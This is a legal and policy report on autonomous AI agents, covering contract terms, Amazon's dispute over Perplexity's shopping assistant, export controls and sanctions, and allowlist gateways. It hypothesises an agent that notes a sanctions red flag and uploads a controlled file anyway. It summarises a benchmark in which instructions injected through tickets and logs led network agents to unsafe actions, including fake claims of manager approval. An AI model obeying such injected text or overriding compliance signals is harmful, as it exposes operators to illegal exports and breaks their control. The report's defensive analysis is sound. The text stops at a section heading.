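Every U.S. state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Section 14 of Maine's version allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent can be any program that acts without a person's review, so the rule covers simple ordering software as well as AI.

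*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), a proposal for recording agents' consent, reads section 14 of UETA as binding the person behind the agent. This slightly overstates the section, which provides that a contract *may* be formed and leaves its terms to ordinary contract law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes more carefully that such agents can "probably" enter into binding transactions for a person. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* adds that UETA applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically. An operator that gives its agent a wallet and lets it shop would struggle to deny that it had agreed.

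Failing to read the terms is therefore a poor defence. The operator may have allowed the service to reuse its data, accepted a low cap on liability or agreed to sue only in a distant court. It can still argue that it had no fair notice of the terms or that a particular clause is too unfair to enforce. Courts developed the rules on notice for people looking at screens, and it is unsettled how those rules apply to software that can read every word.

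In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company used automated queries to collect data about new website owners, and the terms of use appeared only after each answer. The court held the company to the terms because it had made many queries and admitted that it knew the terms. The operator of an agent that saw such terms only after a single call would have a better argument that it was not bound.

Internal purchasing rules do little to protect a company or bank from a counterparty's contract claims. A bank may allow only its purchasing department to sign, but a counterparty that receives a properly authenticated acceptance usually has no way to know this. The bank can therefore be bound by a contract with a vendor it has not approved. For a bank in Europe, the contract may also lack terms that DORA requires. National contract law determines whether the European bank has a contract at all, since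 neither UETA nor DORA settles that question there.

Agents can at least read the terms, which people rarely do. Kadaboina built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted, and the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. He wants agents to record how they interpreted each clause and to check the relevant clause before each action. But MCP and A2A have no standard way to publish versioned terms or store these interpretations. Even if an agent understands a clause, its operator might not have agreed to it.

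Law firms advise operators and developers to involve a person. Melcher, Culp and Harned suggest in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that an agent should pause and show the terms to its user or, at a minimum, log what it accepted and show the user afterwards. Only pausing gives the user a chance to refuse. The log helps to fill in the vendor register, but the operator may already be bound by the terms by then.

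### Services that do not want agents

Some services forbid automated customers. The best-known dispute concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not have permission. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

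Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set that order aside.

The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under either law. They did not rule on contract or tort claims, or on agents that have more autonomy or connect directly to a website's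 servers.

The ruling is less reassuring for an operator than for a developer, because a company that runs a purchasing agent on its own servers connects directly to the service and is also the user. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the court preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms for users. Goldman warns that wider use of such terms could expose people to liability unless they confirm permission for every service they visit. That risk would be much greater with an agent that visits hundreds of unfamiliar services.

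A ban on agents in a service's terms also undermines the approval. If an agent accepts those terms, the operator may be in breach from the first call. A court might instead find that the service never offered agents a contract, leaving the operator with no promises about confidentiality or security to rely on. Whoever approves a service should therefore first check that its terms permit automated use.

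Many agents do not reliably respect even simpler signals. Kadaboina cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which only 6 of 30 agents had an explicit statement that their crawlers obey robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Sixteen had no clear statement. Melcher and colleagues advise developers to respect such files, make agents identify themselves and seek a licence when they need a platform's content for business. An honest agent will sometimes be refused, but a refusal gives it a clear answer.

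### Approving one intermediary

A company's purchasing department can avoid hundreds of separate approvals by examining and approving one intermediary that gives the company's agent access to many services. The agent sends every request to the intermediary, which passes it on, collects one payment and sends one invoice.

When an agent buys through an intermediary, the operator's contract is with whoever sells the service. A reseller sells in its own name, so the operator contracts with the reseller, and the companies behind the services are the reseller's subcontractors. A marketplace only introduces the parties, so the operator makes a separate contract with each seller. Approving the marketplace therefore doesn't approve any of its sellers, even if they all use the same standard terms.

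A reseller settles more, but much of the checking moves down the chain:

| Check | What approving the reseller settles | What remains for each service behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who owns the reseller | Who runs the service, unless the reseller verifies this and passes it on |
| Security | The reseller's own systems | The systems that finally receive the data |
| Contract | A party to sue, within the reseller's liability cap | Whether the reseller has obtained equivalent promises |
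| Register | One entry for the direct supplier | Any subcontractors that the law requires the operator to record |
| Monitoring | One relationship to review | Changes of owner, location or quality |

The arrangement works if the reseller does the remaining checks. It can spread the cost of examining a service over thousands of customers and may do the work better than a small company could. The operator should therefore examine how the reseller admits services, how quickly it removes bad ones and whether it will disclose their names. If anyone with a credit card can list a service, the arrangement simplifies invoicing but provides little vetting.

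Trade groups for US banks propose that supervisors let a bank assess how its direct supplier manages subcontractors, without having to supervise each subcontractor itself. They note that a bank may face legal obstacles even in asking to see a supplier's contracts with others. Under the 2023 guidance, however, a bank may need to monitor more closely if a subcontractor is integral to the service, as a subcontractor that does the actual work usually is.

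EU subcontracting rules limit the use of resellers as a workaround. For critical or important functions, a bank must have time to object before a material change in subcontracting takes effect. If adding a service is such a change, a reseller could not send the bank's work to that service on the morning it was added. The GDPR's rules on sub-processors create the same problem if the agent sends personal data. A reseller is still practical for a salary lookup that involves no personal data.

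An outage at a large intermediary would cut off all its services at once, and if it carelessly admitted a bad service, every operator whose agent picked that service would be exposed. The intermediary could also see requests from many tasks and companies, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Mishcon de Reya advises in *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) that each tool connection should need authorisation and that an agent should receive credentials only for a specific action. Giving an agent one key to the intermediary's whole catalogue goes against this advice.

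Banks already have this kind of commercial dependence on cloud providers. The trade groups write that banks cannot credibly threaten to leave the few dominant cloud and AI companies, and so struggle to get information from them. Campbell (2026) reports in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that US regulators have a similar complaint about the companies that run banks' core systems. The regulators say these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence.

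DORA requires a bank to consider such concentration before it signs a contract for a critical or important function. It also lets EU supervisors oversee providers that are critical to the financial sector, and in November 2025 they designated 19 of them. An intermediary that many banks' agents relied on could eventually be designated too. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is planning an independent body to help certify bank suppliers, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Certification could let banks share the cost of checks without sending all their agents' traffic through one company.

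## Export controls and sanctions

Even if a supplier passes every purchasing check, sending it a particular file can be illegal. Export controls restrict goods, software and technical information that could help a foreign army or a weapons programme. Sanctions restrict dealings with particular people, companies and countries. Both can apply even when no personal data is involved and the parties have no ongoing relationship, so an agent can violate both with a single call.

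Suppose an engineering agent at an Ohio manufacturer is designing a turbine blade made from a single crystal of metal and needs to predict how the blade will behave at high temperature. The agent searches for a simulation service, finds one in South Korea that nobody at the manufacturer has heard of, and is about to upload the design file.

### Whether the file needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Part 732* takes exporters through its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, in more than two dozen steps. Most of them serve to answer five questions:

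1. Do the regulations cover the item? BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes almost everything in the United States and US-origin items anywhere in the world, but leaves out published information and the results of fundamental research.
2. What is the item's classification? The exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List. An item that the regulations cover but the list does not mention is called EAR99, and it rarely needs a licence.
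3. Where is the item going? A country chart shows which classifications need a licence for which destinations.
4. Who will receive it, and for what use? Even an EAR99 item can need a licence if the recipient is on a restricted list or works on weapons of mass destruction.
5. Does a licence exception apply?

The operator can answer the first two questions before the agent starts work, because it already has the file. Technical information needed to develop or produce single-crystal turbine blades is on the control list, and exporting it to any country except Canada requires a licence unless an exception applies. An engineer could label the file on the day it is created. The agent's software would then need no information about the service to block the file from being sent abroad. A drawing of an ordinary steel bracket is probably EAR99, and it could go to most companies in South Korea.

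Labels become less reliable as the agent changes the files. An agent that adds a pattern of cooling holes to an uncontrolled drawing may turn it into a controlled one. Someone who understands the technology has to set rules for when a changed file needs a new classification.

### When an upload is an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Uploading the blade design to a server in Seoul is therefore an export, even if nobody there opens the file, the service charges nothing, or it deletes the file an hour later. If the service forwards the design to a third country, that is a re-export, which may need its own authorisation.

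Choosing an American service does not always avoid the problem. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting a foreign person inspect something can count as a release if the inspection reveals the technology. If a simulation fails and a support engineer on a temporary work visa opens the file to find out why, the manufacturer may have exported the design even though it never left the country. An agent cannot check for this risk in the service's Agent Card, which does not list the nationality of support staff.

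### Why encryption does not solve it

Properly encrypted files can cross borders without counting as exports. BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* sets four conditions for sending, taking or storing technology in this way:

- The technology is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it. The data must stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may receive the means of decryption.
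- The encryption meets a US government standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the data in a country in Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data merely passing through such a country over the internet do not count as stored there.

The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so the manufacturer could keep an encrypted backup of the blade design in Seoul as long as it alone held the key. The State Department's rules for military technical data contain a similar exclusion, which can be read in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

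Unlike a backup service, a simulation service has to read the design file. An ordinary encrypted web connection protects the file only on its way to the service. Many websites also let a content delivery company decrypt their traffic and pass it on, which gives a third party the means of decryption.

The manufacturer would gain little by arguing that the Korean service is itself the intended recipient and that the encrypted upload therefore meets the definition. BIS requires a comparable authorisation for handing over a key or password if the sender knows this will result in an unauthorised release of the technology. The exclusion also covers only sending, taking and storing, so it does not cover a service that decrypts the design and runs calculations on it.

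If a published simulation program can do the job, the agent's safer option is to download it and run it on the manufacturer's own computers, so that the design never leaves Ohio.

### Licences that name the recipient

The manufacturer needs a licence to send the blade design to Seoul, unless an exception applies. Its application describes the item, the parties and the intended use, and the licence authorises only the transaction described. No existing licence covers a service that the agent found this morning. If the manufacturer already has a licence for a different Korean service, the agent can use that service within the licence's terms, but it cannot switch to the new one, even if the new one is cheaper or faster.

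Filling in the application takes 29.7 minutes on average, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and an agent could presumably do it faster. The government's decision takes much longer. BIS and the other reviewing departments have up to 90 days in an ordinary case, and more if they need further information. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that processing slowed on average over the period it covers, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

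Licence exceptions are more promising for agents because they work like the general permits that Biber and Ruhl describe. An exporter may use one without applying if the item, the country and the use meet its conditions. But some exceptions require the recipient's cooperation. For example, Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many exports to close US allies, requires the recipient to sign a statement before the first shipment. A service could prepare this statement in advance, but the agent would have to obtain it before sending the file.

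### Screening a name

List screening can clear a service that the agent has just found. The US government publishes a combined list of parties that the Commerce, State and Treasury Departments restrict, and software can search it in milliseconds. For the bracket drawing, this search might be most of what the manufacturer needs.

The search needs the company's legal name, which the agent may not have. The company's address also may not show whether a licence is needed. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes BIS guidance from May 2026 under which advanced computing chips need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the recipient is elsewhere. A shipment of these chips to a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Seoul would therefore need a licence, while a shipment to an independent Korean company might not.

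Screening can also extend beyond the immediate counterparty. In guidance for financial institutions, BIS recommends checking customers and, where appropriate, those customers' own customers against lists of companies that have shipped certain sensitive goods to Russia since 2023. An agent that can identify only the service it calls cannot supply the names needed to screen parties beyond that service.

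### The owners behind an unlisted name

Most US sanctions come from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Americans and American companies may not deal with people or companies that OFAC has blocked. The ban generally covers receiving services as well as sending money, so even a free call to a blocked company's service can breach it.

Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, the ban extends to any company in which blocked persons together own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, so two blocked shareholders with 25 per cent each are enough. The company itself need not be on any list, so a clean search result for the Korean service is weak evidence unless the manufacturer also knows who owns it. Commercial databases sell ownership information, but they probably have the least information on the small, new companies that an agent might find.

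Civil liability for sanctions violations is strict, so OFAC can penalise a company that did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was dealing with a blocked person. Criminal penalties require wilful conduct. Under the main sanctions statute, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the fixed maximum applies even to a one-cent call. In practice OFAC considers the company's compliance programme, the harm done and whether the company reported itself, and many cases end with a much smaller penalty or a warning. Good screening can therefore help reduce the operator's penalty, but it does not make a prohibited call lawful.

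Apple's settlement with OFAC in 2019 shows how automated screening can fail. Apple agreed to pay $466,912 after hosting and selling apps from SIS d.o.o., a blocked Slovenian company. Its screening tool had failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's system, with "SIS d.o.o." on OFAC's list. Apple had a developer account and a legal name to check, while an agent often has less information about a counterparty. OFAC also lists some cryptocurrency wallets, so software can check the destination of a payment made during a call. However, a blocked person can easily open a new wallet.

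Unlike American sanctions rules, EU sanctions regulations generally exclude liability for people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would breach the rules. An operator that let its agent pay anonymous services would still have to explain why it had no cause for suspicion.

The Commerce Department has tried to adopt an ownership rule like OFAC's. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive some or all of the items it controls. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities, according to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that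 the rule was modelled on OFAC's. The Affiliates Rule also covered companies owned by parties on a separate list of military end users.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it through 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, a company does not fall under the Entity List merely because a listed party owns it. Software that searches only for names on that list could become inadequate within weeks, and it is already inadequate for OFAC's rule.

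The two files in Ohio would fare differently with different recipients:

| Recipient in Seoul | Blade design | Bracket drawing |
|---|---|---|
| A service named in the manufacturer's licence | Allowed within the licence's terms | Normally allowed |
| A newly found service with no listed owners | Barred without a new licence | Normally allowed after screening |
| A newly found service, 60 per cent owned by a company on the Entity List | Barred without a new licence | No automatic bar while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, but the manufacturer should investigate |
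| A newly found service, half owned by a person OFAC has blocked | Barred by sanctions as well as export controls | Barred by sanctions |
| The manufacturer's own encrypted storage, to which only it has the key | Not an export | Not an export |

The middle three rows may look identical to the agent. In each, it sees a web address in South Korea and a description of a simulation service.

### Red flags and what an agent knows

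Many export rules depend on what the exporter knows about the end user or end use. In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS tells companies to look for red flags, which are unusual circumstances that suggest an unlawful use or destination. Its examples include customers that have little or no business background, are reluctant to explain the end use, or share senior managers with a company on the Entity List.

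The Korean service sells to the manufacturer, but under export law it is the recipient of the design. The guidance is therefore relevant, even though BIS wrote it mainly for companies selling goods. A service that went online yesterday and gives no company address would match at least one of the descriptions in the guidance.

If there are no red flags, an exporter may generally rely on what the customer has told it and has no duty to verify it. This makes fast transactions easier. For the bracket drawing, software could request the service's legal name, location and intended use of the file, screen the answers and proceed. But an agent that connects to a bare API may receive no such statements for the operator to rely on.

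A red flag creates a duty to inquire. If the exporter cannot explain the red flag, BIS advises it to refrain from the transaction or submit the facts to BIS and wait. An exporter that goes ahead risks a finding that it knew of the violation. The law firm Davis Polk notes that under one of BIS's general prohibitions, "knowledge" can include awareness of a high probability of a violation, and that BIS can infer that awareness from conscious disregard of the facts or wilful blindness.

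BIS warns in its guidance that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, but the guidance does not mention software. An agent might record in its working notes that a service appears to belong to a company on the Entity List, and then upload the file anyway. The operator could argue that no person knew this. BIS could reply that the information had reached the company in the normal course of business and was in its own records. BIS has the better argument, particularly if the operator used the same notes to choose between services. No court or regulator appears to have decided the point.

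A company does not escape liability by keeping its agent ignorant, for example by telling it not to look up who owns a service. BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. But an agent that reads widely will come across far more possible red flags than a busy purchasing clerk. Its operator needs software that stops the upload when the agent notes a red flag, because a warning that somebody reads a week later would make the company's position worse.

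In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a US appeals court held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties for export violations without proving that the exporter knew of them. Knowledge matters where a rule makes it part of the violation, as the newest rule on computing power does.

### When the customer is an agent

Providers of computing services have the opposite problem, because they may not know who is behind the agent that calls them. For many years this mattered little under US export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over the internet. A US company could let foreign customers run software on its servers if they could not download it and received no code, licence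 key or controlled technology. A simulation service in Ohio would usually not have exported anything just by running a calculation for an agent in Seoul.

BIS narrowed that position on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is aimed at foreign companies that use American chips remotely because they cannot buy them. An exporter now needs a licence to export advanced chips to any destination if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule covers direct and indirect access, but not commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media companies.

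Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's computing speed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. Its use of the word "aggregate" suggests that BIS will add up the use of all the companies concerned, in which case many small customers could reach the threshold together.

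The rule also applies after the chips have been delivered. A data centre in Malaysia that starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even if it was not involved in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check their customers thoroughly, including their direct and indirect ownership. When the customer is an agent, a data centre needs to know which company runs it, where that company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and whether the agent is buying for somebody else. The data centre can learn none of this from a payment from an unidentified wallet. An account in the name of a Singapore start-up shows only which company runs the agent, and the start-up may be reselling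 the computing power to a company in Shenzhen.

One agent that rents a few chips for an hour is far below the threshold. A data centre could in principle cap the combined use of its unidentified customers at a small share of the threshold and count them all as Chinese, so that it would stay under the threshold whoever they turned out to be. This would not excuse it from the checks that BIS expects, and a US provider would still face strict liability under sanctions for a rental of any size.

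Some licences require the exporter to name its remote users in advance. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to export certain AI chips to China case by case, where before it had presumed it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the conditions include customer checks and safeguards on remote access. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. An exporter cannot list an agent in advance if it does not know who operates the agent until the agent contacts it.

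A provider that is unsure who its customers are may also close its service to everyone. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, restricting access by foreign nationals. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to ensure compliance (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026, *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*). Agents that depended on the models, including agents run by American companies, lost access to them.

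Griffin, McKenna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI in Payments* that existing law can allocate responsibility for what agents do, but that practical proof of who an agent acts for and with what authority is missing. Their publisher, GLEIF, oversees a global system of company identifiers and so has an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion still fits the computing rule well, because the rule is clear about which customers matter and the provider's difficulty is recognising them.

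### The EU's dual-use rules

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, also starts with a list of controlled items. It treats electronic transmission out of the EU as an export, along with making listed technology available online to somebody outside the EU. If the turbine manufacturer were in France, its agent could normally use a simulation service in Germany without an export authorisation, since only the most sensitive items need one within the EU. The regulation has no equivalent of the American exclusion for encrypted files.

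Member states issue individual authorisations, each for one exporter and one end user or recipient, so these do not cover a newly found service. The regulation also provides general authorisations that do not name the recipient. One, EU001, covers exports of most listed items to the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Japan and a few other countries, but not South Korea. Once the French manufacturer had met the registration and reporting conditions, its agent could find a Swiss simulation service during a task and lawfully send it many controlled designs. The manufacturer would still have to screen the service for sanctions and stop if it knew of a forbidden end use.

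### No official guidance on agents

Neither BIS nor OFAC appears to have published guidance, or announced an enforcement case, about agents that choose their own recipients. Companies that sell compliance tools have begun to publish their own interpretations. Kiteworks' *ITAR, AI Agents, and Controlled Technical Data* argues that the State Department's rules on military technical data apply to agents exactly as they do to employees, and that the deemed export rule extends to agents that call external APIs.

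That is probably right, because the rules make no exception for a transfer that software starts by itself. Kiteworks also treats access alone as triggering the obligation. The Commerce Department's rules are narrower for data that stay in the United States, because an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals the technology. The difference doesn't matter for a file that the agent uploads to Seoul, because sending it unencrypted is already an export.

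## Allowlists of approved services

Processor contracts, supplier agreements and export licences all require somebody to clear a counterparty before the agent deals with it. An operator can comply most simply by limiting its agent to services it has already cleared. An allowlist is the list of those services. A gateway, which is software between the agent and the outside world, enforces the list in five steps:

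1. The language model proposes a call to a service and supplies the data to send.
2. The gateway looks for the service's address on the list. If it finds no entry, it refuses the call and returns an error to the agent.
3. If it finds an entry, it compares the call with the entry's conditions, such as the kinds of data the service may receive.
4. It adds the operator's credentials for the service and forwards the call. The agent never holds the credentials itself.
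5. It logs the call, whether it forwarded or refused it.

The operator also has to close the other routes to the internet, such as a browser or code that the agent runs.

AEPD advises controllers to specify in the agent's configuration which services it may reach, and to keep a catalogue of services that also serves as an allowlist. The catalogue should cover internal databases as well as outside companies. The catalogue also stops calls to services that a language model sometimes invents. AEPD suggests a narrower limit for each use of the agent. For example, an agent that answers questions about regulations does not need web access if the operator has given it an up-to-date collection of them.

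### What an entry contains

A list of web addresses shows only where the agent may connect. A useful entry also records what the operator approved, so that the gateway can test each call against it. An entry for the Swiss salary tool might look like this:

| Field | Example | Question for the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Registered name, company number and owners | Is the company or an owner on a sanctions list today? |
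| Version | The service's address and a digital fingerprint of its tool description | Do both still match? |
| Permitted data | Job title, city, years of experience | Does the request contain anything else? |
| Country | Switzerland, for storage and for staff access | May this kind of data go there? |
| Contract | Reference number and date of the terms | Is the contract still in force? |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 | Has the date passed? |

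The AEPD would add to the entry how reliable the service is and which contexts it suits. The entry approves only one use of the company. If the same company also analyses CVs, that service needs its own entry and a processor contract.

The operator can limit what a listed service receives by setting rules on arguments, the values the agent fills in when it makes a call. The operator can require the job title and city to come from fixed lists and the experience to be a number, so no field can hold a CV. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, treats arguments as one of several levels at which operators should limit access. Others include which tools the agent can see and how much data a tool returns.

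Some arguments are hard to restrict. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence that builds lists of permitted values from an agent's earlier harmless runs, but only for values from a finite or slowly changing set, such as recipients, accounts and file references. It leaves out message texts and web addresses because they change with every call. Argument rules therefore work well for a salary lookup and poorly for a translation service, which has to accept free text.

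### Why the check sits outside the model

An operator could write the list into the agent's instructions, but hidden instructions in outside text, such as a service's description, could override it.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk with agents that manage computer networks. The attacks placed malicious instructions in material such as tickets and logs, and some claimed that a manager had already approved a change. Without a defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5 per cent of 240 attacks. Safety instructions in the prompt reduced this to 25.6 per cent, and a second review by a language model reduced it to 10 per cent. A gate outside the model, which checked the official approval record before allowing a change, stopped every attack.

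The three models were small and old, so today's best models would probably resist more of these attacks. An operator that needs a contract for every transfer still cannot rely on a model that only usually follows the list. The gate's perfect score also rests on the assumption that attackers could not alter the approval record. An allowlist needs the same protection, and the agent itself must not have permission to edit it.

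Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, likewise argues that something outside the agent has to decide its permissions. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar position from EU law. They include limiting privileges outside the language model among the compliance problems specific to agents.

### What an allowlist preserves

With an allowlist, the operator can complete all five steps of approval before the task. Suppose the employer in Paris wants its agent to use the skills platform in Singapore. Its staff can identify the company, assess it, sign the standard contractual clauses, record the decision and arrange regular reviews, even if this takes two months. The agent can then call the platform in under a second.

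The same preparation works for a supplier agreement under the AI Act, a bank's due diligence under DORA or an export licence that names the recipient. It also helps a provider argue under the AI Act that it foresaw the agent's choice of service. The agent can no longer deal with companies the operator has not yet considered, but it can still choose among the listed services.

### The cost in interrupted tasks

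Suppose a task needs $n$ services, and each is on the list with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the agent finishes without needing an exception is

$$P = p^n$$

With $p = 0.95$, the chance that a task goes through without an exception is 0.81 if it uses four services and 0.60 if it uses ten. To get 95 per cent of ten-service tasks through without an exception, the operator would need $p$ to be about 0.995.

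Four services is a plausible number for one task. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 201 tasks that needed an average of 3.76 MCP servers each. That average partly reflects their design, because they built each task around two to five servers.

Approvals are rarely independent in practice. If the operator approves services in bundles, so that either all of a task's services are on the list or none are, then $P$ equals $p$, or 0.95, however many services the task needs. If instead no task ever lacks more than one service, $P$ is $1 - n(1-p)$, or 0.50 for ten services. Every other pattern gives a value between these two.

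Gaps probably cluster in unusual tasks. Suppose 80 per cent of tasks are routine, with $p = 0.99$, and the rest are unusual, with $p = 0.79$. The average is still 0.95, but for ten services

$$P = 0.8 \times 0.99^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.79^{10} \approx 0.74$$

This is better than 0.60. However, only 9 per cent of the unusual tasks, for which dynamic discovery would be most useful, finish without an exception.

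A task with an exception can still succeed if the agent finds a substitute on the list or a person approves the missing service. An operator can estimate $p$ for its own work by running the agent on test data while the gateway only logs the calls it would have refused.

No published study appears to have measured how many tasks fail because a company is missing from an allowlist. The closest evidence comes from other access controls. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tested a coding agent whose programs could make only certain requests to the operating system, such as opening particular files. The agent solved 8.24 per cent of 85 tasks when fixed rules alone decided which requests to allow, although no attack succeeded. It solved 72.94 per cent when a language model decided the requests that the rules did not cover.

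In normal runs of that system, the fixed rules settled almost 97 per cent of requests. A typical task involved about 28,000 requests, so even a small gap in the rules affected nearly every task. An agent calls far fewer companies, so the loss from an allowlist of services should be much smaller.

An allowlist that simply permits or forbids each tool can block legitimate work even when a task needs only one permission. Shayoni and colleagues also tested a static allowlist that left out the tool for changing network settings. It blocked every change that people had properly approved, while the gate that looked up the approval record allowed them all. The benchmark contained only ten such cases, each run with three models, but the result supports using entries with conditions rather than a plain yes or no for each tool.

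*TACT-Bench* (2026) shows that refusing authorised calls can cause agents to fail their tasks. In 1,242 harmless conversations, a guard that applied a policy checklist delayed 175 authorised calls until the agent completed a step such as asking for confirmation. It never approved another 147, which occurred in 101 conversations, and the agent failed its task in 100 of those conversations. Total failures rose from 91 without a guard to 174 with it.

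### When a listed service changes

After approval, a company can change its code, terms or sub-contractors while its address on the list stays the same.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, software packages or connection address. Many of these changes were only rewritten descriptions, but 370 servers (4.2 per cent) had moved their connection to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

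Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reports less change in the same registry. About 12 per cent of entries changed within 30 days, and three quarters of those with enough observations never changed in 89 days. The two studies are compatible, because Kraishan's percentages leave out servers with a single version. About 21 per cent of the whole registry had changed.

Both studies probably understate the problem, because the registry does not record what a server's individual tools do. Liu and colleagues examined the published versions of 515 servers and found that 54.6 per cent of the original tools had since changed or disappeared. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of security threats, MCP software does not alert users when a tool's definition changes. An operator that wants a warning therefore has to build the check into its gateway.

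The usual check is version pinning. The operator records the exact version it approved, preferably with a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and the gateway refuses anything else. Kraishan recommends pinning both the software package and the host.

Pinning works best for software the operator runs on its own machines. If the service runs on the supplier's servers, the operator can pin the address and the tool description, but the supplier can still replace the code behind them. Even installed software can change its behavior without a new version number, for instance because it relies on a remote system. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 59 tools repeatedly over eleven weeks in *ProbeID* and found that seven gave different responses under the same version number.

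Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's responses to test questions at approval and asking some of the same questions again before use. AEPD recommends a similar practice, golden testing, which compares a system's current results with results known to be correct. Such tests could reveal that a salary tool has started to return wrong figures, but they cannot detect a tool that gives the right answer while secretly copying the request to someone else.

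A service's terms need their own check because, as AEPD warns, online providers often change them unilaterally and may even alter the service without notice. AEPD tells controllers to assess the terms when they design the system and to reassess them "dynamically or automatically" afterwards. Software could download a supplier's terms every day and compare them with the approved text. If a clause on data reuse has changed, it could suspend the supplier's entry until a lawyer has read the new clause. AEPD also wants operators to decide when updates go live and to be able to return to an earlier version.

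Checks at the gateway cannot show whether a listed service passes the data to a new sub-contractor, so the operator depends on the supplier to announce the change. Some listed services can also send data to almost anyone. An email service, for example, delivers to any address, so approving it without restricting recipients lets the agent send data to counterparties that nobody has cleared.

### The postmark-mcp package

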